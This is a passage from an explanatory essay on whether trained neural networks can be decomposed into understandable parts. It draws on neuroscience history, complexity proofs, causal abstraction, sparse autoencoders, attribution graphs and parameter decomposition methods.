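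More recent experiments have narrowed down which cells can trigger recall. *Deconstruction of a Memory Engram Reveals Distinct Ensembles Recruited at Learning* reports that reactivating cells that had responded to the shock triggered recall, while reactivating cells that had been active in the box before the shock did not. As a control, the researchers shocked other mice as soon as they entered the box, which left no time to associate the two. These mice did not freeze when their shock-responsive cells were reactivated, so the effect depended on a learned association and not just on pain.

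Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across...*, searched 247 regions of the mouse brain for parts of one fear memory. A region scored high if learning activated many more cells there than sitting in the home cage did, and if learning and recall activated similar numbers. By this measure, 117 regions probably held part of the engram. In a second experiment, they checked whether the same cells were active during learning and during recall three days later. This happened more often than chance in 88 regions, and the two lists agreed on about 60 percent of regions.

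The team then used light to stimulate tagged cells in 12 regions. Stimulating nine of them caused freezing, including seven that nobody had shown to hold part of this kind of memory. In those seven, stimulating randomly chosen cells had no effect. Two of the three regions where stimulation did not cause freezing were sensory areas that had also failed both earlier tests. The third, in the thalamus, had passed the first test but not the second, so some of the 117 regions are probably false positives.

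Roy and colleagues also used a drug to activate tagged cells in several regions at once. Recall became stronger as they increased the number of regions from one to three, and with three it was comparable to natural recall. Adding a fourth region did not strengthen recall significantly.

Lashley was therefore partly right. The memory was not in one place, and the gain from adding regions looks a little like mass action. But he was wrong to think that only the amount of tissue mattered, because particular cells triggered the memory and random cells in the same regions did not. Researchers have also learned more about where the memory is than about what each part of it does. Roy and colleagues suggest, for example, that the cells in one midbrain region produce the freezing itself, but most of their suggestions about function rest on what was already known about the regions. It is also unclear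 how far the findings apply beyond fear. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review, notes that the field's main principles come almost entirely from studies of unpleasant memories.

### Decisions in the mouse brain

Research on decision-making has gone the other way. Earlier researchers had linked steps in decision-making to particular brain regions, but they could sometimes silence such a region without much effect on behavior. The evidence was hard to combine because each laboratory recorded from a few regions chosen in advance, with its own task and analysis. The founders of the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration among neuroscience groups in Europe and the United States, already expected decisions to involve many structures working together. In *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues (2017) wrote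 that the relevant signals were spread across the brain.

The later tool was the Neuropixels probe, a thin device that records from hundreds of neurons at once. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports 699 probe insertions in 139 mice, made by 12 laboratories across 279 brain regions. The recordings contain 621,733 units, some of which combine the signals of several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these, from 201 regions.

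In each trial, an image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to move it to the center and earn a drop of water. For long stretches, the image appeared on one side 80 percent of the time. When it was faint or missing, the mouse had to rely on which side had been more common recently. The mice chose correctly in about 81 percent of all trials and about 59 percent of those with no visible image.

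The team tested how widely the brain represented each element of the task:

- **The side of the image** was the most restricted signal. Only 0.5 percent of neurons responded to it in the first 100 milliseconds, once the team held other variables constant. The signal appeared in the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and in the primary visual cortex after about 42. It appeared in several midbrain and hindbrain regions only after 100 to 120.
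- **The coming choice** affected 4 percent of neurons in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. Some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, while much of the cortex had weaker ones.
- **Reward or failure** was detectable in nearly every region.
- **The speed of the wheel** was detectable in 163 of the 201 regions.

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems produces a given behavior. Here a better tool clearly confirmed that activity is widely distributed. But the data do not establish integration in the strong sense, because they cannot show whether each system makes its own contribution to the decision. The orderly spread of the visual signal suggests at least some division of labor. Some of the widespread activity may also have had little to do with the decision. For instance, the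 reward signal followed a rhythm of about ten cycles per second, which matched the mice's licking.

Newer recordings seem to support this. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication underlying flexible sensorimotor sequences*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) trained mice to make complicated sequences of licks and recorded from their brains using probes with four times the recording capacity of the previous model. They could read details of the movements from more than 20 brain regions.

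Research on vision provides a smaller example. In 1982 Ungerleider and Mishkin distinguished two pathways through the visual cortex, one for recognizing objects and one for locating them. But the pathways turned out to be connected at several stages. As Bechtel recounts, van Essen and Gallant proposed in 1994 thinking of them as streams that mostly flow separately but sometimes send tributaries to each other. The distinction between the two pathways survived, but with more interaction than the original account allowed.

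### The microprocessor test

It is hard to tell whether a method has found the right parts of a brain, because nobody knows what the right parts are. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari game console. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old video games, and Jonas and Kording treated three of them, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviors.

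Engineers explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded instruction controls units that store numbers or do arithmetic. These units are made of smaller circuits, such as adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip and as much data as they wanted, but their methods did not recover this hierarchy.

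| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one of the games needed | No transistor is specialized for a game; they form general-purpose circuits |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
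| Average the activity in each area of the chip | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are byproducts of the computation |
| Test whether past activity in one area helps predict activity in another (Granger causality) | Some real influences, but none from the accumulator to the registers in *Pitfall* | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

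The study is good evidence that methods can fail on a system that does decompose. It also weakens an inference that Hendrycks and Hiscott draw from language models that keep working after researchers remove whole layers. Jonas and Kording found 1,565 transistors, about 45 percent of the total, that they could disable without stopping any of the games from starting. The more likely explanation is that starting these games does not use every transistor, but someone who knew only this result might conclude that the chip's individual parts hardly matter.

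But the methods mostly went wrong by suggesting false parts, such as a transistor for *Donkey Kong*. They did not lead to the conclusion that the chip had no parts. The study is therefore as much a warning to people who announce that they have decomposed a system as to people who announce that it can't be done. The same caution applies to the brain-wide map, since a region can carry information about a choice without helping to make it. (Meshulam and colleagues also used Granger causality, and they found mostly two-way influences between regions throughout the brain.)

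The test was harsh in some ways. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive, and they simulated only the first ten seconds of each game. They think disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They could also have looked for adders if they had known adders existed. But the chip should have been easier to analyze than a brain, because it is small and deterministic and engineers designed it in modules. Nobody designs the internal organization of a trained neural network this way, so the study cannot show that a network has parts to find.

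### How much the record can support

A handful of famous cases is a poor guide to how often verdicts of integration fail. People retell the story of Buchner because he succeeded. A program that searched for parts, found none and lost its funding is much less likely to appear in a textbook. Suppose scientists reached 100 verdicts of integration and later overturned 30. If textbooks described half of the reversals but only a tenth of the verdicts that held up, a reader would learn of 15 reversals and seven lasting verdicts, and would conclude that about two-thirds of such verdicts are wrong, when the true share is 30 percent. Nobody seems to have the real figures. Finding them would require a list of verdicts compiled without regard to how each one turned out.

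Attempts at decomposition can also fail permanently. Flourens was arguing against Franz Joseph Gall, who around 1800 had assigned mental traits to particular places in the brain. Later scientists revived the idea that functions are localized in the cortex, but not Gall's map.

The reversals also took decades. Almost 40 years passed between Traube's proposal and Buchner's juice, and 46 between Flourens's conclusion and the experiments of Fritsch and Hitzig. Researchers first triggered a memory by stimulating tagged cells about 60 years after Lashley's 1950 paper. If a reversal took as long for neural networks, it might come too late to affect decisions about how to divide research effort now.

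Research on networks will probably not follow this schedule. In each of these cases, scientists had to wait for a physical way to reach the parts. Interpretability researchers already have full access to a network's internals, so they should be able to test a new idea in days or weeks.

But this advantage weakens the historical argument. Past attempts often failed because nobody could get at the parts, even though they existed. That explanation mostly doesn't apply to neural networks. Traube had roughly the right idea but no way to test it, whereas interpretability researchers can run almost any test but don't know which parts to look for. Jonas and Kording were in the same position with their chip, and they thought better theories would have been the most obvious help. A new theory of what a network's parts are could arrive next year or never, and the history of laboratory instruments is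 little help in predicting which. Reversals within neural network research are probably a better guide, though there have been fewer of them.

Even the successes fell well short of full decomposition. Buchner separated one activity from the yeast cell and left the rest of the cell unexplained. Roy and colleagues confirmed that nine of more than a hundred candidate brain regions help to store one kind of memory. These results refuted the claim that an activity had no identifiable parts. The historical record therefore gives more support to the expectation of finding the mechanisms behind particular behaviors of a network than to the expectation of explaining the whole network.

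## What mathematical results say about better tools

No one seems to have proved mathematically that no tool could find the right parts of a neural network. Such a proof would settle a question that the history of biology can't, and it would be the strongest possible reason to work on something else. Researchers have proved several discouraging results about how long a search for parts can take and how easily a wrong account can pass for a right one, but none of these shows that trained networks have no parts to find.

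### Integration that depends on the choice of coordinates

Consider a layer that takes two values, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and computes two new ones:

y<sub>1</sub> = 1.5x<sub>1</sub> + 0.5x<sub>2</sub>

y<sub>2</sub> = 0.5x<sub>1</sub> + 1.5x<sub>2</sub>

Each new value depends on both old ones, so the two units look integrated. But suppose a researcher keeps track of u = (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and v = (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)/√2 instead. Adding the two equations shows that the layer multiplies u by 2, and subtracting them shows that it multiplies v by 1. Neither quantity affects the other. The apparent integration came entirely from the choice of coordinates. (Near-decomposability, Herbert Simon's measure of how weakly parts interact, depends on this choice too.)

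Real networks follow a step like this with a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In the state (1, −1), for example, u is 0 and v is √2. The two equations leave this state unchanged, but the ReLU then turns it into (1, 0), where u and v both equal 1/√2, so a state that contained only v now also contains u. If the layer runs again, u doubles to √2 while v stays at 1/√2, though someone tracking only u would still expect u to be zero.

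No other linear coordinates solve the problem. When both outputs are positive, the ReLU leaves them unchanged, so any coordinates that work everywhere must separate the two equations. Apart from rescaling, only u and v do that.

Even so, u and v remain useful, because they describe the outputs exactly whenever both are positive. If only y<sub>1</sub> is positive, the ReLU replaces both u and v with their average, and a similar rule applies if only y<sub>2</sub> is positive. If neither is positive, both u and v become zero. These four rules cover every case and amount to a small contextual decomposition in Burnston's sense. But a layer with n ReLU units can have as many as 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of active and inactive units, which for 100 units is more than 10<sup>30</sup>. Whether anyone could describe a large network this way depends on how many combinations occur and how many can share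 a rule.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network contains a small circuit for some behavior, a program would still have to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how quickly the work of finding such a circuit grows with network size. They considered multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks that also form part of every transformer, and treated single neurons as the parts of a circuit.

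In their basic problem, a program receives a network, one input and a number k. It must find a set of at most k neurons that still produces the network's output on that input when all the others are removed, or report that no such set exists. Trying every set is impractical, because a network of 1,000 neurons has about 10<sup>301</sup> of them. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly but for which no known method always finds solutions quickly. A fast method for any of these problems would yield fast methods for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

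The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because then even checking a proposed circuit seems to require a search through the inputs. In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, and "NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

| What the program must find | For given inputs | For every possible input |
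|---|---|---|
| At most k neurons that reproduce the output by themselves | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete (believed harder than NP-complete) |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that include some of every circuit able to reproduce the output | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Fast | Unknown |
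| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast | Unknown |

Finding the smallest circuit remains difficult even with limits on the network's depth or the circuit's size. Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximation, including methods that only have to succeed with high probability, and found that none makes the search feasible.

These proofs show that no single fast program is guaranteed to work on every network. They are not evidence that a network is integrated, because a circuit can exist and still be hard to find, just as a large sudoku can have a solution that takes a very long time to work out. If anything, they weaken claims of integration that rest on failed searches, since any fast search method will probably miss some circuits that exist.

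The proofs also help explain how existing tools behave. Conmy and colleagues introduced an automated method in 2023 that goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one that has little effect on the network's behavior. Because the method is fast, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table. But it is well suited to finding what Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal circuits, which contain at least one neuron known to be essential. A program can find one by removing neurons in any order until the output changes, then putting the last neuron back. The resulting circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful, may fail on other inputs and may depend on the order of removal. Researchers have reported similar problems with circuits found by automated tools.

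Adolfi and colleagues recommend that researchers ask more modest questions and find out which features of a network make a question hard. For example, a team can feasibly check whether a behavior would survive the loss of any small set of neurons from a suspect group if that group is small, even when the network is large. Researchers can also translate the local version of the basic problem into satisfiability, a standard logic problem with existing solvers that often work well, though without a guarantee.

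Such results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the problem. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved hardness results for abstract models of biological networks, but according to the 2025 paper, work on such models cannot inform circuit discovery in artificial networks. The 2025 proofs are about circuits made of neurons. Searching for circuits made of learned features, or of simpler pieces of the weights, is a different problem and might be easier or harder.

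### When several explanations pass the same tests

A fast search that succeeds may still return only one of many possible answers. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations determine a single value for it. Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that several incompatible algorithms could match the same network perfectly by the usual standards, and that a single algorithm could match several parts of a network's activity. They also found explanations for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. These results come from particular tests on toy networks, so they do not prove that explanations of large networks can never be unique.

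*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of the problem. One is underspecification, where the observations are insufficient to choose between competing explanations. The other is overdetermination, where the network itself contains several pathways that could each produce the behavior on its own.

In a simple case of overdetermination, units a and b both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher claims that a carries the signal and b is idle, and another claims the reverse. Both accounts predict the right output for every input. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, since both circuits contain one unit, and switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output. But if the researchers set the input to 0 and force b to 1, the output becomes 1, which refutes the claim that b is idle. Forcing a to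 1 instead refutes the other claim, and the researchers learn that each unit can back up the other.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions for overdetermination and, for underspecification, limiting the kinds of explanation that researchers will accept, for instance by preferring simpler ones. It also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights as a control. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the huge number of comparisons. In a similar demonstration in the paper, a simple probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights had some success at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Comparing results with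 those from a random network eliminates some false discoveries of this kind and makes others look much smaller.

Non-identifiability means that too many divisions of a network seem to explain its behavior, so it doesn't support strong integration. It undermines any verdict that rests only on an explanation having passed the usual tests. It is also no reason to prefer the alternatives to decomposition. Probes also find patterns in random networks, and tests of behavior alone are especially prone to underspecification, because many different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

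An explanation may not have to be unique. Two accounts that agree about every input and intervention a team cares about serve that team equally well. The danger is that accounts that agree in every test the team has run may disagree about a case it hasn't tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that such accounts can diverge without limit on new data. It therefore proposes that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, then report how often it gets them wrong and their own uncertainty.

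Other researchers are trying to prove when an explanation deserves trust. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that looking for a concept to match a neuron resembles ordinary machine learning in reverse, and uses this to derive formal guarantees about how faithful and stable such a description is. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for automated circuit discovery. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that as tools improve, the harder question becomes how observations support a claim about mechanism, and they propose five principles for making such inferences. If they are right, more precise measurements of a network's activity might not by themselves resolve the disagreement about integration.

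### Mappings flexible enough to fit almost any algorithm

Since linear coordinates could not separate the two units once the ReLU had mixed them, a researcher might try non-linear ones. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm, so finding a match is uninformative.

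Their work concerns causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm computes an intermediate value and uses it to produce an output. Researchers run the network on one input, but replace the activity that is thought to hold this value with the corresponding activity from a different input. They check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that turn out as predicted.

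Since the value may not be stored in particular neurons, researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and convert the result back. The change from x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> to u and v is a simple alignment map. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

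Sutter and colleagues proved that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that meets five conditions. (The match covers swaps that use values produced by actual inputs, which are the ones researchers usually test.) The conditions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
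3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
4. The network's neurons can be grouped in an order that fits the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the theorem holds because a layer's activations contain everything about the input. A sufficiently complicated map can use this information to compute what the algorithm would do, then produce activations that lead to that output. The algorithm is then attributed to the network even though the map computes it.

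The last condition means that "any algorithm" covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network. But in experiments, the problem also appeared in networks that could not perform the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights had learned to do this. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose the answer. With nonlinear maps, this algorithm perfectly matched models of every size even before training, when their weights were still random.

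Linear maps better distinguished models that had learned the task from those that had not. As the largest model learned the task, the maps' accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's, and they came close to a perfect match only once training was complete. But they sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that linear maps too can contribute something the network lacks.

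Sutter and colleagues also trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, where its accuracy was low. They accept that their theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting, in which a map fits known cases without capturing anything general, and that it doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of inputs, one of three proposed algorithms scored only around 50 percent, even with nonlinear maps. The researchers suspect that their maps were not powerful enough.

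Given this result, a perfect match under a very flexible map is not evidence that a network has the parts in question. A claim of strong integration, meaning that no division of the network fits, is equally uninformative unless it specifies which divisions are allowed, because some complicated map will nearly always fit. For example, researchers could claim that no set of linear directions explains the network's behavior on inputs they did not use to find those directions. An experiment could disprove that claim.

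Requiring a map to work on new inputs seems the best constraint available, since an explanation that fails this test is little use for predicting behavior. Requiring maps to be linear is riskier, because there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, so researchers could miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more convincing but admit that they can't justify this intuition formally.

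*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out a separate difficulty with causal abstraction. Under the formal definition, an algorithm either matches a network or doesn't, which makes it hard to reason about explanations that are partly right. The paper suggests distance measures instead. These would suit the question of full decomposition better, because a division that accounts for nearly all of a network's behavior is still only an approximation.

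### Whether trained networks are worst cases

Worst-case proofs have to cover even networks designed to defeat a search, which could be far harder to take apart than those gradient descent produces from ordinary text. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon and colleagues (2026) note that neural networks train and generalize better than classical theory could guarantee or explain. They expect a successful theory to resemble physics, with accurate predictions about typical networks instead of guarantees about all of them.

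Adolfi and colleagues are less hopeful. They acknowledge that trained networks might have an internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because automated methods so often return flawed circuits. The flaws could instead come from choosing the wrong parts, since the methods they discuss mostly search among neurons and other built-in components.

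Some evidence suggests that training pushes networks toward common solutions. Simon and colleagues review studies in which networks with different starting weights, architectures and even kinds of data developed similar internal representations, and the similarity increased as the models became larger and more capable. For some training objectives, theorists have proved that networks that reach the best possible solution will develop similar representations if the data come from a suitable process. If such results held for large language models, researchers could prefer explanations that recur across independently trained networks, which would leave fewer competing explanations to choose between.

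But nobody knows how widely this convergence holds, and how strong it looks depends on the measure of similarity. Convergence also isn't evidence that the networks decompose, because two networks could learn the same representation and both be strongly integrated.

A theory of training would help more if it showed why separable parts should form. Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make: that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, that particular components carry out particular tasks, that each feature matters for only a small share of inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. They hope mathematics can show when each assumption holds. One possible route starts from the common belief that training favors simple functions. If theorists could say exactly what kind of simplicity training favors, they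 could ask whether the simplest solution to a task tends to contain sparse features and circuits.

They list both questions as open problems, along with how to define a feature formally. They expect progress within a decade but think building up to a theory of large language models will take considerable time. The theory they have in mind would describe broad statistical properties of networks and leave out most of the detail. Interpretability researchers could therefore use it to learn what kinds of parts to look for, but they would still have to find the parts of any particular model.

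## How decomposition methods have fared in experiments

Researchers have tried to take trained networks apart without such a theory. They have treated neurons, directions in activation space and pieces of the weights as the parts, and each change solved some problems and exposed others. In several cases the difficulty came from the method rather than the network. But nobody has fully decomposed a language model, even a very small one.

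### Neurons and superposition

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so anyone who counted only neurons as parts would have had good reason to think that networks are integrated in the strong sense.

The superposition hypothesis offers another explanation. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that a network can represent more features than a layer has neurons. It gives each feature its own direction in the layer's activations and lets the directions overlap, which works as long as most features are absent from most inputs. They demonstrated this with a small network that squeezes its input x through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it:

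x̂ = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants and x̂ is the rebuilt input. Suppose three features have to share a layer of two neurons. W can assign them three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and b can be zero. If only the first feature is present, the network computes (1, −0.5, −0.5), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0), the correct output. If the first two features are present together, it computes (0.5, 0.5, −1), so both come out at half strength. This arrangement works well if features rarely occur together. But each neuron responds to at least two features, so studying the neurons one at a time would not separate the features.

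Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, call superposition a central obstacle to localization and expect it in any highly connected network that has to represent more than it has room for. In the example, though, only localization to neurons fails, because anyone who knows the three features' directions can easily separate them.

### Sparse autoencoders

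A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for these directions. Researchers run a model on a large amount of text and record the activations x of one layer. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list of numbers, f, most of which should be zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>f + b<sub>dec</sub>

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f<sub>i</sub>|

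The first line, the encoder, calculates how strongly each feature is present. Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature, so the second line rebuilds the activations as a sum of a few directions. Training minimizes the loss. Its first term penalizes reconstruction error and its second penalizes activity in f, with λ setting the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Neither term depends on what the model later does with the activations, or on whether a person can understand the features. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce features that the model uses and that people can understand.

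Early results were encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. People found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024, Templeton and other Anthropic researchers applied the method to the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with as many as 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and when the team amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Together, these results were strong evidence that large models contain many directions with recognizable meanings.

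### What the autoencoders left unexplained

A large collection of recognizable parts can still leave out much of what a network does. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations of one layer of Sonnet, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. Researchers can also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites the result for GPT-4. With an autoencoder's output in place of one layer, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10 percent of its pretraining computation. This measure can make a small loss look large, because the later stages of training use a lot of computation for small improvements. But the loss came from replacing only one layer, and a full decomposition would have to replace them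 all.

Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. This suggests that the remaining error does not come only from rare features that a bigger dictionary would capture.

The features also depend on the settings. A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger one had three. Sometimes a feature also misses cases it would be expected to cover. One that seems to detect words beginning with "s" might not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. The features also vary with the random seed, which determines the random numbers used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders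 with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, Meta's open model, changing only the seed, and found that only about 30 percent of the features were the same.

One relatively innocent explanation for this last result is that a layer might contain far more features than the dictionary has room for, so that two training runs each find a different selection of real ones. Even then, a researcher couldn't present either list as *the* parts of the network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) includes among its reasons for trying a different method the lack of a standard set of units, reconstruction error, and doubt about whether sparsity is a sound substitute for interpretability.

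In 2025 Heap and colleagues reported a more worrying result. They trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, then used a language model to describe the features and score the descriptions. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers. An untrained network still passes along information about which words are in the text, so an autoencoder can find directions that match particular words. These features may be understandable, but they can't reveal a learned mechanism because the network hasn't learned any. An understandable feature is therefore weak evidence of a successful decomposition unless researchers also show what the feature does.

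Early sparse autoencoders underestimated the strength of every active feature because their loss included a penalty on feature strength. If a single feature is present with strength a and the autoencoder assigns it strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = a − λ/2. Later autoencoders, including OpenAI's for GPT-4, remove this bias by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists splitting, duplication and instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. Their disappointing performance on practical tasks has added to the doubts about them.

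### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A list of features describes a network's state at one point, but not how one state leads to the next. Researchers have tried connecting sparse autoencoder features into circuits, but the results have been unwieldy. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that some of these circuits contain thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections.

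A transcoder is a related tool that copies a step of computation instead of a state. It receives the input to one of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and learns to predict the output, again using only a few active features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP. In 2025 Anthropic used these to build attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches its answer to one prompt. The procedure is roughly as follows:

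1. Replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features.
2. Keep the attention patterns that the original model produced on the prompt, and add error terms so that the final output is exactly right.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one and to the answer.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little, and group the rest by meaning.

For example, the team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, so the model seemed to work out the state first. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This result is much better evidence than a plausible label, because the proposed mechanism predicts it.

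However, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so this figure is not a measured success rate for ordinary text. Without the error terms, the replacement model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. The graphs therefore do not explain most of these prompts well, and where they do, the error terms may conceal part of the mechanism.

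Gao and colleagues describe two further limits. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they do not fully explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The connections between features are also noisy unless filtered by a particular prompt, so researchers get a clean circuit for each prompt but not for the model as a whole. Anthropic's later work traced attention patterns back to features, but it rarely produced simple circuits because the relevant computations are spread across several attention heads.

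### Decomposing the weights

A transcoder imitates a layer using a different kind of function. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to connect the explanation to the layer's weights. For example, an engineer might understand the features but still not know which weights to edit to correct a mistake.

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. Braun and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list, θ, and look for components P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub> and so on that meet three criteria:

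- **Faithfulness.** The components add up to the original weights: θ = P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + … + P<sub>C</sub>.
- **Minimality.** On any given input, a small number of components is enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity.** Each component uses as little computational machinery as possible, meaning that it involves few layers and few independent directions.

A decomposition can be faithful and still fail the other criteria. Treating the whole network as one component is faithful but not simple, and a list of individual neurons is faithful but would need too many parts for each input. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may lie in several layers but could still form one component. Removing that component should affect only the answers that depend on the fact.

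The team tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In the toy model of superposition, it found a separate component for each feature. The other two networks computed more functions than they had neurons, and one of them spread the computation over several layers. APD recovered the known mechanisms with small error in all three. These tests show that a network can have separate mechanisms that a method can find, even if its neurons and layers look thoroughly mixed.

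APD needed too much memory for larger networks because each component was as large as the network itself. Its successors divide every weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. The newest, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), also tests the pieces more strictly. An auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is for a given input, and VPD then tries removing many different combinations of the unimportant ones.

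VPD tries removing different combinations of pieces because removing all the supposedly unused ones together can hide their effects. If piece A adds 1 to an output and piece B subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, so a test might wrongly dismiss both as unused. Removing only one changes the output, which shows that the network is using them. VPD samples some combinations at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.

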